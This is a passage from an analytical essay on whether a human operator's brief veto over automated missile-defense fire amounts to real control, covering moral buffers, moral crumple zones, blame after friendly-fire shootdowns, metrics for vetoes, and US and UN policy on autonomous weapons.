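The interceptors are at an earlier stage. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed ground tests of components such as propulsion and data links. Flight tests, which will require an interceptor to reach a designated point in space, will begin in 2027 if Congress provides the money, which was in doubt in autumn 2026. Guetlein plans to finish a first version of Golden Dome, connecting existing defenses, by 2028 and a second, with newer technology, by 2035.

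The first version of Golden Dome may therefore leave people more time to decide than the debate about space suggests. If it relies on the existing Ground-based Midcourse Defense against intercontinental missiles, crews would have about ten minutes, by the earlier estimate.

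## Who feels responsible, and who is blamed, when the check fails?

An operator who thinks of a shot as the machine's decision has less reason to look for a mistake in it. If the shot was wrong, investigators, courts and the public decide how much to blame the operator, and they may hold the operator far more responsible than the operator felt at the time.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, used the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an automated interface puts between operators and their sense of responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described a moral crumple zone as a human role whose occupant is blamed when a system they hardly controlled goes wrong. Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

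### The moral buffer

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, starts with physical distance. People who can't see what their actions do to others know about the harm only in the abstract. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her figures, 70 percent refused to go on when they could see the person, compared with 35 percent when he was in another room. (The 70 percent comes from a version in which volunteers had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. When he was simply in the same room, 60 percent refused.)

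The computer then starts to look like someone who could be responsible. Software that acts alone and gives little feedback can seem to have a will of its own, and airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. In one study, 29 computer science students interviewed about computer errors tended to hold the computer at least partly responsible, despite their technical background.

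A record of good advice gives software authority. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but busy doctors who have seen it make many accurate predictions may come to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves that the computer chose to end life support.

People who feel less accountable may also check less. Cummings's best evidence for this is a flight simulator study in which participants who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes in relying on the automation and did better overall. The study supports a link between accountability and checking, but it doesn't establish that a screen reduces accountability.

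Cummings describes a military tool for planning strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make planning deaths feel more like a game, but she did not measure whether it affected anyone.

Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to make less effort in a group. That conflicts with the case for a second opinion. Suppose one person alone catches a mistake half the time. Two people checking independently will still catch it more often, unless working together reduces each one's chance below about 29 percent, since 1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.5. If the second person only repeats the first one's view, a much smaller reduction removes the benefit.

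The moral buffer fits missile defense imperfectly. Many of Cummings's examples concern people who know that their decision may kill someone. A Patriot operator who accepts the label "missile" believes that nobody is aboard the target. The label therefore hides the moral question of whether to kill someone, so the operator feels no reluctance to kill that the interface could reduce. The operator may also be where the missile will land, which is a strong reason to take the decision seriously, but not necessarily to hold fire.

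Cummings discusses the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes incident mainly as failures of display design. She offers no evidence that those crews felt less responsible.

### Does automation make people feel less responsible?

Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own action has caused something. Psychologists can measure it indirectly, because people perceive the delay between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is. A longer estimate of the delay suggests a weaker sense of agency.

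In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied this method to people supervising a simulated aircraft. When an alarm warned of a conflict with other traffic, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. The researchers varied how much of this procedure was automated, using four levels. According to a later review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants' estimates of the delay grew gradually longer as the automation did more.

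*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to those of a short veto. In the study, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots who had to decide whether to attack. They had 15 seconds in some rounds and 4 in others, with or without advice from an AI system. After seeing the result, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

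The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. The effect could be larger in a system that fires by default, because its operator can let a shot go ahead by doing nothing, whereas these participants had to choose each attack themselves.

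The same group reported a more complicated result in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets said they felt less responsible when either an aggressive or a cautious AI advised them, yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult rounds. Reported responsibility and sense of agency can therefore change in different directions.

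People may also feel more responsible again when they notice that the machine is wrong. In *Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with cadets and officers as drone operators, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously bad. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially when they had little time, but they seemed to adjust this feeling when its advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make them more likely to follow bad advice. A Patriot crew looking at a convincing false track has no obvious sign of an error, and may learn of the mistake only after firing.

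Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't blame me* that having a real choice matters more than having many options. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system left each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those who had two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in less than 2 percent of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone.

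A veto in missile defense is a better choice than that refusal, since it can save a friendly aircraft. It formally gives the operator two options, and having two options was enough to preserve felt responsibility in the experiment. But if operators have no time to find a reason for a veto, their situation is more like having one option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which designers could add to make oversight look real.

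Giving orders can weaken the sense of agency too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which people who followed coercive orders felt less agency than people who chose freely. Those who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If this holds in air defense, a commander who turns on automatic mode might consider the operator responsible for each shot, while the operator assumes that the commander has already decided.

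### The moral crumple zone

Elish studied what happens to operators after an accident. In her account, designers give software control of routine operation but leave a person to take over in an emergency. The person has less to do but is formally as responsible as before. American aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that a computer flies most of the time.

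When something unusual happens, the person gets control late, with little practice and often with poor information. Elish's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

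Certification makes it hard to blame the machine. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had met its standard, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. News reports focused more on them than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other planes because of icing. A missile defense system could meet a similar standard by giving its operator a fixed number of seconds to veto, even if no one could judge a track in that time.

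Early news coverage reinforces the blame. Less than two weeks after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indicator the operators used instead was misleading. Later reports described these problems but did not displace the first explanation.

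Elish objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and leaves out the errors of designers, managers and regulators. She doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. Focusing on the operator protects the technology's reputation, which is why she considers the crumple zone more than another word for a scapegoat.

Her most recent case, still unfolding when she wrote, was a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

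Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to software. The technicians had no way to know at the time that the machine had malfunctioned. The crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, public accident in which someone appeared able to intervene.

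Her evidence consists of selected accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States. It explains how operators come to absorb blame, but can't establish how often.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments on blame have different results depending on what they compare. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies of automated cars. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, but in the other they blamed automated drivers more.

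*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a harmful mistake in a bank's loan office, made by a team of either two people or one person and an AI system. They assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI rather than another person. The researchers attribute this to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to act differently.

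Participants did this even when they imagined themselves as the human teammate, which seems to contradict the moral buffer. But the Belgian experiments compared working with an AI to deciding alone, while the loan studies compared an AI teammate to a human one. Both results can be true if an AI relieves people of some responsibility, but less than another person would.

Observers also consider who carried out the act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI whose joint activity led to bank accounts being hacked. When one gave a general instruction and the other independently chose to hack, participants put more blame on the one that hacked, whether human or AI. By analogy, people might blame an operator more for approving a bad shot than for failing to veto one that the system fired itself.

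A machine can't pay damages or go to prison, so someone else has to bear its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to harm, such as a faked kidnapping or lost data. At first, 36 percent of them assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that the law doesn't allow this, the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant judgments, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The remaining judgments are evidence against a universal crumple zone, because the company that deployed the AI could also absorb the blame.

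*Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment that compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with "the AI system was used to advise". The wording changed whom people held responsible, especially if they had little experience with such systems. Official statements that "Patriot misidentified" an aircraft may have a similar effect.

### One short veto, two judgments

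Suppose a system in automatic mode labels a track as a supersonic sea-skimming missile, and the operator has nine seconds to stop the shot. By the earlier estimates, that is too little time to find evidence beyond the label. The software has chosen the target and will fire unless stopped, so an operator who lets it fire may reasonably feel that they hardly made the decision.

If the target was a friendly jet, investigators will find that the operator had the authority and a working control to stop the shot but did not use them. The operator's formal power is the same whether they had nine seconds to decide or nine minutes. Investigators also know that the jet was friendly, and they can spend months looking for evidence that the operator had only seconds to find.

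If no independent evidence could have arrived in time, even a perfect operator would have missed the mistake. Investigators who check only whether the operator used the veto can't tell this case from one in which the operator ignored good evidence.

The loan studies allow a rough test of whether automation itself widens the gap between felt responsibility and blame. With an AI teammate, participants gave another person 64.1 points of responsibility and themselves 55.6, a gap of 8.5. With a human teammate, the gap was 9.8. Participants held others more responsible than themselves in both cases, and the AI did not widen the gap. But nobody in the scenario had a veto or a time limit, the conditions that matter most here.

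### What happened to the people involved

| Case | Official consequences | Fit with the crumple zone |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No discipline, and a later medal for the captain's time in command | Poor, although the official explanation centered on the crew |
| British Tornado, 2003 | No finding of negligence and no discipline | Poor |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | A board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Good, if the Army issued it |
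| Flight 752, 2020 | Prison sentences for ten people | Partial |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | New captain about a month later, other measures secret | Unclear |
| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | No discipline | Poor |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Reprimands for the captain and the officer in charge of the control room | Poor, because they had time and control |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | Loss of his post for the officer who switched off the defenses | Poor, because he made that decision himself |

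The Tornado case is the clearest exception. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. But its published explanation protected Patriot's reputation in another way, by attributing the misidentification to the jet's failed IFF equipment, whereas the British inquiry had also criticized Patriot's broad criteria for recognizing a missile.

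After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement in the seconds after launch. Hawley called the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. He doesn't say whether the Army issued it.

The Vincennes investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread or misreported its data. Elish describes this pattern of faulting people rather than the technology, but in this case no one was punished. Admiral Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. In 1990 Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's commander.

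Victims' relatives sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the law did not allow such claims over combat operations. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million in public money without admitting legal liability. Neither the crew nor the manufacturers bore any legal responsibility.

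Iran treated those near the launcher much more harshly after the destruction of Flight 752. In April 2023 a military court sentenced the commander of the missile system to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. The court found that the commander had fired without authorization, which gave him more control over the shot than Elish's typical operator has, but he also had a misaligned launcher and was working without the airliner's departure clearance. An association of victims' families called the trial a sham that shielded senior officials. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine then took Iran to the International Court of Justice, alleging among other things that it had failed to prosecute those responsible fairly.

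In the Gettysburg case, it is harder to tell whom or what the Navy blamed. The War Zone reports that Captain Justin Hodges was "relieved and replaced" a little more than a month after the shootdown. The Navy also uses "relieved" for a routine change of command, so the word doesn't show that he was punished. Investigators called his decision wrong, but also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, so it did not treat the technology as faultless.

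Investigators also looked beyond the ship and concluded that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but would not describe them. Without the names and penalties, outsiders can't tell whether the Navy blamed the people who had control over the decision or those nearest the firing key.

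Officials publicly punished people after one of the five mistaken shootdowns, Flight 752, and after two of the three attacks on ships that failed to defend themselves. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Gettysburg penalties are secret. But an American officer comparing Stark with Vincennes could conclude that holding fire endangered a career more than firing by mistake.

### Commanders who accept the responsibility

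One objection to the crumple zone idea is that military commanders knowingly accept responsibility. U.S. Navy regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute". Captains accept this responsibility when they take command, along with authority over the crew's training, the firing rules and the mode of the weapons. On this view, they agreed in advance to be held responsible for an automatic shot, and that gives them a reason to prepare well.

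This is a good answer for a captain who approved the ship's firing rules months earlier. It is weaker for a junior operator using a mode that a commander chose and software that a contractor supplied. Even a captain can't meaningfully consent to the effects of a fault that nobody has reported. Having to answer for a mistake is also different from being morally guilty of it. A navy can replace a captain it no longer trusts without claiming that the captain controlled everything that went wrong.

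A commander may also accept responsibility and face no consequences. Three days after Flight 752, General Hajizadeh publicly accepted full responsibility. People below him went on trial, but he kept command of the Guard's aerospace force until an Israeli strike killed him in 2025.

### If everyone shares the blame

The opposite danger is that investigators will spread the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the "problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example. So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible. The Tornado inquiry similarly found fault with the software, the training, the missing codes and the aircraft's equipment, and the American investigation ended with nobody disciplined.

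Some philosophers fear a more complete gap in responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The weapon learns from experience and chooses its own targets, so no one can fully predict or control its actions. Existing missile defenses fit this example poorly. People wrote Patriot's classification criteria, chose its mode and decided how to train its crews, and they could answer for those choices.

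Militaries could reduce both dangers by assigning specific duties before an accident. One officer might be required to approve the criteria for calling a track a missile, and another to make sure each new watch knows about faults in the IFF equipment. Investigators could then hold people responsible for duties they had the time and information to perform. Punishing only the last person who could have stopped the shot would leave the earlier failures uncorrected for the next crew.

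Elish also suggests rethinking certification to cover how people and machines work together. For a missile defense system, that would mean testing ordinary crews on false tracks with the same few seconds they would have in combat. If most crews failed to stop the shot, the military would know before an accident that it could not fairly blame the next operator for the same failure.

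## When does a veto count as human control?

An operator who can stop a launch has a veto, but whether that veto amounts to control depends on what the operator can know and do before the launch. The standard is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced in 2013. A year later, the group gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information, which falls short of the standard.

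### Five conditions

Writers on the subject differ on what an operator with a veto needs in order to have meaningful control. In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre asked for informed, conscious decisions by trained operators using a tested weapon. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, also wanted people to be able to intervene in time. Bode and Watts require operators to understand the situation around them and how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They also require that operators be able to question the system's choice and abort an attack.

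For a veto in missile defense, these lists amount to five conditions. The operator needs enough time to check the track and information that doesn't depend on the software's label. The operator must also be competent, which includes knowing how the system tends to fail, and must have the power to stop the shot, which requires a working control and the authority to use it. The fifth condition, which the lists mostly leave implicit, is a realistic chance that the operator would refuse. An operator who expects punishment for every missile that gets through may never veto a shot, even when the other four conditions are met.

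The table applies the conditions to three kinds of engagement, using the times and cases described earlier.

| Condition | Close-in gun against a missile | Patriot against a ballistic missile | Patriot or Aegis against an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | About 6 s between lock-on and gunfire if the missile is supersonic, 17 s if subsonic | About 25 s for a short-range missile, none for a medium-range one on the battery's own radar | About 15 min for a high-flying aircraft, none before a low-flying one releases its weapon |
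| Independent information | Little, unless the ship's other sensors have already tracked the missile | Satellite warning or another radar, if the links work | IFF, radio calls, flight schedules and other ships, if the equipment works |
| Competence | A simple task, but the crew must know which aircraft are nearby | Poor in 2003, when training left out false tracks, and better by 2017 | Varies, and the watch on USS Gettysburg didn't know its IFF was faulty |
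| Power to stop the shot | Before firing, or between bursts | Before launch and in flight | Before launch, and in flight if the interceptor accepts the command |
| Real prospect of refusing | Low, with a missile seconds from the operator's own ship | Low if the battery seems to be the target, though one crew reportedly held fire in 2003 | Fair, since crews often warn an aircraft and wait |

A gun crew facing a supersonic missile has a working veto switch but meets almost none of the other conditions. For a Patriot crew facing a short-range ballistic missile, whether the veto counts as human control depends on whether a warning from outside the battery arrives within the 25 seconds. Crews facing a high-flying aircraft can meet all five conditions, but that only gives them an opportunity to judge well. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having minutes to decide, correct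 data on its own consoles and a captain who had already held fire once.

More of one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another. A crew whose IFF and radio have both failed can do little with fifteen minutes, and an operator who has been told never to question the software gains nothing from a perfect data link.

### Has a nominal check become normal?

Bode and Watts argue that militaries have come to accept much less than this. They describe a change in norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate, which need not be written down. Militaries bought and operated air defenses that left operators little more than a few seconds at a screen, and this came to be accepted as enough human control without a government announcement or public debate. If governments negotiating a treaty take existing practice as their guide, they may write this weak standard into law.

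Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces the practice to the 1960s, when designers feared that crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles and gave more and more of the work to the machine. This left operators with too little to do for most of a watch and too much in an emergency, when they often have only "a couple of seconds". Bode finds similar compromises in drones that circle until they find a target and in software that recommends targets to commanders.

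Current proposals offer some support for this argument, since even people who want stricter rules for other weapons tend not to want them for these defenses. American policy exempts some supervised defenses from its extra reviews, and ARI would exempt systems that intercept munitions from its five-second minimum. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, was willing to accept Phalanx and Iron Dome.

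But an exemption can also mean that people recognize the control as weak and tolerate it because the alternative is to let the missile hit. Such an emergency exception need not lower the standard for other weapons. Showing that the norm has spread would require evidence that governments cite air defense to justify weak control elsewhere. Bode's comparison shows similar practices in other weapons, which is some evidence of spread, but the same demand for speed could have produced them independently.

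Militaries have also tightened control after accidents. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, for example, the Army kept Patriot's launchers on standby. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but consider them tactical, because they did not lead anyone to question whether to add more automation.

They want their conditions to become limits in international law. Read strictly, those limits would forbid a close-in gun from firing automatically at a supersonic missile, since no operator can scrutinize the target in six seconds. The crew would have to either approve each shot by reflex, which no one would consider control, or give up their last defense. The conditions are much easier to defend when the target is an aircraft, because crews then often have time to meet them.

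### The reply that control comes earlier

Many military lawyers and officials argue that people exercise control before the attack begins, so it is a mistake to look for it only in the last few seconds. Someone chooses the weapon's mode, the area it covers, the type of target it may engage and how long the setting lasts. On this view, a captain who permits automatic fire at sea-skimming missiles for half an hour, in waters with no friendly aircraft, has made a considered decision about every shot that follows.

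In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control, neither of which requires a person at the trigger. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

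The British Tornado case shows how a system can fail the first of these conditions. Commanders wanted Patriot to shoot at Iraqi missiles, but its criteria were so broad that they also matched a friendly jet, so the system was not responding to the commanders' reasons. Choosing better criteria months earlier could have given commanders more control than having a faster operator.

Limits on area and duration can also do a great deal. If n friendly aircraft an hour pass through the covered area, the setting lasts T hours, and the software mislabels a share m of them as targets, then without any vetoes:

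expected mistaken shots = n × T × m

Suppose m, the chance that the system fires at a friendly aircraft in range, is 1 in 1,000. A captain who turns on automatic fire for half an hour, with two friendly aircraft an hour coming into range, exposes one aircraft to that risk. A battery with the same software and default that stays in automatic mode for 500 hours, with 20 friendly aircraft an hour coming into range, exposes 10,000 and would mistakenly fire at ten of them on average.

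The reply therefore works when few friendly objects can meet the conditions for firing, the setting is active only briefly, and whoever chose it knows the local traffic and the system's faults. MANTIS guns firing at mortar rounds over a closed airfield would qualify. So would the Aegis practice that Captain Galluch described to Scharre, in which a crew tests its firing rules against local traffic and activates them only against a particular threat.

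Human control through an earlier decision fails when the software puts an object in the wrong category, as with the F/A-18 in 2003, because the decision was about the category. It also fails when circumstances change and nobody revises the setting, or when the person who chose the setting lacked important information. For example, a commander who doesn't know that an error occurs can't set sensible limits on it.

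The five conditions are also a fair test of the commander's earlier choice of mode. The commander usually has plenty of time and can consult other people, but it is less certain that he or she has a real prospect of refusing. If a service treats automatic mode as the normal setting, as Army guidance did by 2002, the commander may be approving a default much as an operator approves a label.

Some arguments for earlier control also underestimate how hard it is to identify objects in the air. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as an Army Ranger to argue that machines should not make lethal decisions in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, because the sky is uncluttered and telling objects apart there is "straightforward". Radar can find an aircraft more easily than a camera can find a gunman in a ruined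 street. But the crews in Iraq and aboard USS Gettysburg had trouble establishing whose jets they were shooting at, even though they had found them easily.

### What "in the loop" leaves out

Describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop captures very little of this. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, urges the Pentagon to stop using the phrases and points out that which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes turning the system on, but merely on the loop if it covers only the car's adjustments to its speed. Patriot's automatic mode can be described either way, since a person decides to turn it on but not to fire each interceptor.

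The labels also don't specify how much the person must contribute. DiNapoli cites a law review article that lists nine roles for a human in the loop. One is to correct the system's errors, which is what people usually expect of a veto. Others are to slow the process, to take legal responsibility, and to be a "warm body" whose job the system preserves. A person in any of these roles counts as in the loop.

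DiNapoli's military example is C-RAM, the land-based gun that protects bases from rockets and mortars. An operator has only a short time to certify the target before the gun fires. A former operator described the job as pressing a button, close to the limit of how fast a person can react, to authorize the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. The label "in the loop" covers both this operator and an officer who spends ten minutes investigating an aircraft.

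Finally, the labels draw attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In one mode, another station could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station had it. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 case may have similarly misunderstood what an order did in a particular mode.

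DiNapoli would replace the labels with "meaningful human control," which people can exercise at different stages of development and use. He applies this argument to missile defense as well as targeting. The new term is an improvement because it also covers control by designers and commanders. But "meaningful" has no agreed minimum either, so an official could apply the new term to the C-RAM operator as easily as the old one. The old labels also indicate whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing, which is important to know.

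### How to measure a veto

One way to make "meaningful" more precise is to count the shots operators stop. Suppose the software chooses the wrong target in 10 of 1,000 engagements (1 percent), and an operator stops half of the wrong shots and 2 percent of the right ones. The veto prevents 5 errors but lets about 20 threats through (2 percent of 990), so only about one veto in five is correct.

More generally, let w be the share of proposed shots that are wrong, h the share of wrong shots the operator stops, and f the share of right shots the operator stops. If a wrong shot does harm F and a missed threat does harm M, the veto reduces total harm when:

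F/M > f(1 − w)/(hw)

In the example, the operator would do more good than harm only if a wrong shot were at least about four times as bad as a missed threat. If the software were wrong only once in 1,000 shots, a wrong shot would have to be about 40 times as bad. If it were wrong in two of 11 shots, as Patriot was in 2003, the same operator would do more good than harm even if a wrong shot were only a fifth as bad as a missed threat. A second layer of defense, such as a close-in gun, would also lower the ratio. If the gun stopped half of the 20 threats that the operator let through, the ratio in the first example would fall from about four to two.

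The two rates also distinguish judgment from habit. An operator who approves everything has h and f of zero. An operator who vetoes 2 percent of shots at random lets the same 20 threats through but prevents only one wrong shot in 5,000 engagements. The operator in the example is 25 times as likely to veto a wrong shot as a right one, which takes judgment. That veto is a genuine check, although most of the vetoes are mistaken and such a check can do more harm than good.

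Combat provides too few errors to measure h. If operators stopped 5 of 10 wrong shots, the true rate could be from about 19 to 81 percent. Trainers can get a better estimate by inserting false tracks into exercises. If crews stopped shots at 50 of 100 false tracks, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent. The false tracks would have to be rare, because a crew that expects one every hour will look for it. At one per watch, the test would take 100 watches.

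Repeating the test without a time limit would show what to fix. If crews stopped half of the false tracks in 25 seconds and 90 percent with unlimited time, the short window would be the main problem. If they stopped half either way, they would need better information or training rather than more time.

### American policy

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires no such measurement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the "human judgment" that the directive requires means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate without manual control. American policy has in effect adopted the view that control comes earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

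Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon exempts supervised defenses against time-critical or saturation attacks from this review, but only if their targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. That word does not clearly exclude crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside.

A weapon counts as supervised only if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators have the least chance of doing this in a time-critical attack. The definition makes more sense as protection against a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong targets, because an operator who couldn't have judged a gun's first burst may still stop the second.

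Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The military must test them under realistic conditions, review their legality and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform itself. Patriot's launcher order in 2003, which could mean "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

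The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reasons for it and its expected duration. But a defensive weapon that is exempt from the review doesn't need a waiver, so this law would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about it.

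### The 2026 revision and the UN talks

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

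In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline was September 3, and the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Faster approval would make little difference to defenses that already skip the senior review. Weaker testing could matter more, because a service would need thorough tests to learn that its software mistakes jets for missiles.

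Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). For missile defense, the effect of such rules would depend largely on what "authority" means. A captain who turns on automatic mode has authority over the shots that follow, so a law could require human authority without giving any operator a usable veto.

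Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. In 2019 their group of experts agreed on principles that refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". Bode notes that governments broadly agree that people should keep control, but not on how much is enough. The group works by consensus, and it had until the treaty's 2026 review conference to draft elements of a possible agreement. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the same year.

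For missile defense, the most important choice in these talks is whether to judge human control across a whole operation or at each use of force. Bode and Watts consider the moment of use decisive. A treaty that adopted their view would require major changes to how militaries use automatic air defenses, while one that judged control only by earlier decisions could leave current practice unchanged. Negotiators could also combine the two by requiring a human check of each target whenever time allows and strict limits on area, target type and duration when it doesn't.

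### A five-second minimum

The five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more specific than any of these rules. It would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive it when necessary for a mission, provided Congress received notice.

ARI bases the number mainly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. It interprets these studies as showing that people need at least three seconds to gain even minimal awareness, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. Seven seconds is at the low end of the evidence, since drivers in the main study kept improving for 7 to 12 seconds or longer.

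ARI also cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to identify friendly forces, and treats this as a sign that long reviews have a drawback. But the delays in that research made the information out of date. An operator who spends ten seconds looking at a live track still has current information, though the missile gets closer in that time.

The five-second minimum would seldom change a missile defense engagement. Five seconds is a negligible part of the 15 minutes available for a high-flying aircraft and about a twelfth of the 64 seconds for a subsonic sea-skimming missile. It is more than half of the nine seconds for a supersonic sea-skimmer, but the exemption for incoming munitions covers both missiles. The rule would mainly prevent a system in automatic mode from firing at an aircraft or boat as soon as it labeled the target hostile.

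ARI argues that such a delay would not be new to the military, because Aegis and Patriot already give their supervisors a "low single-digit" number of seconds. If that figure is right, some of those windows would be shorter than the proposed minimum, which counts against the comparison.

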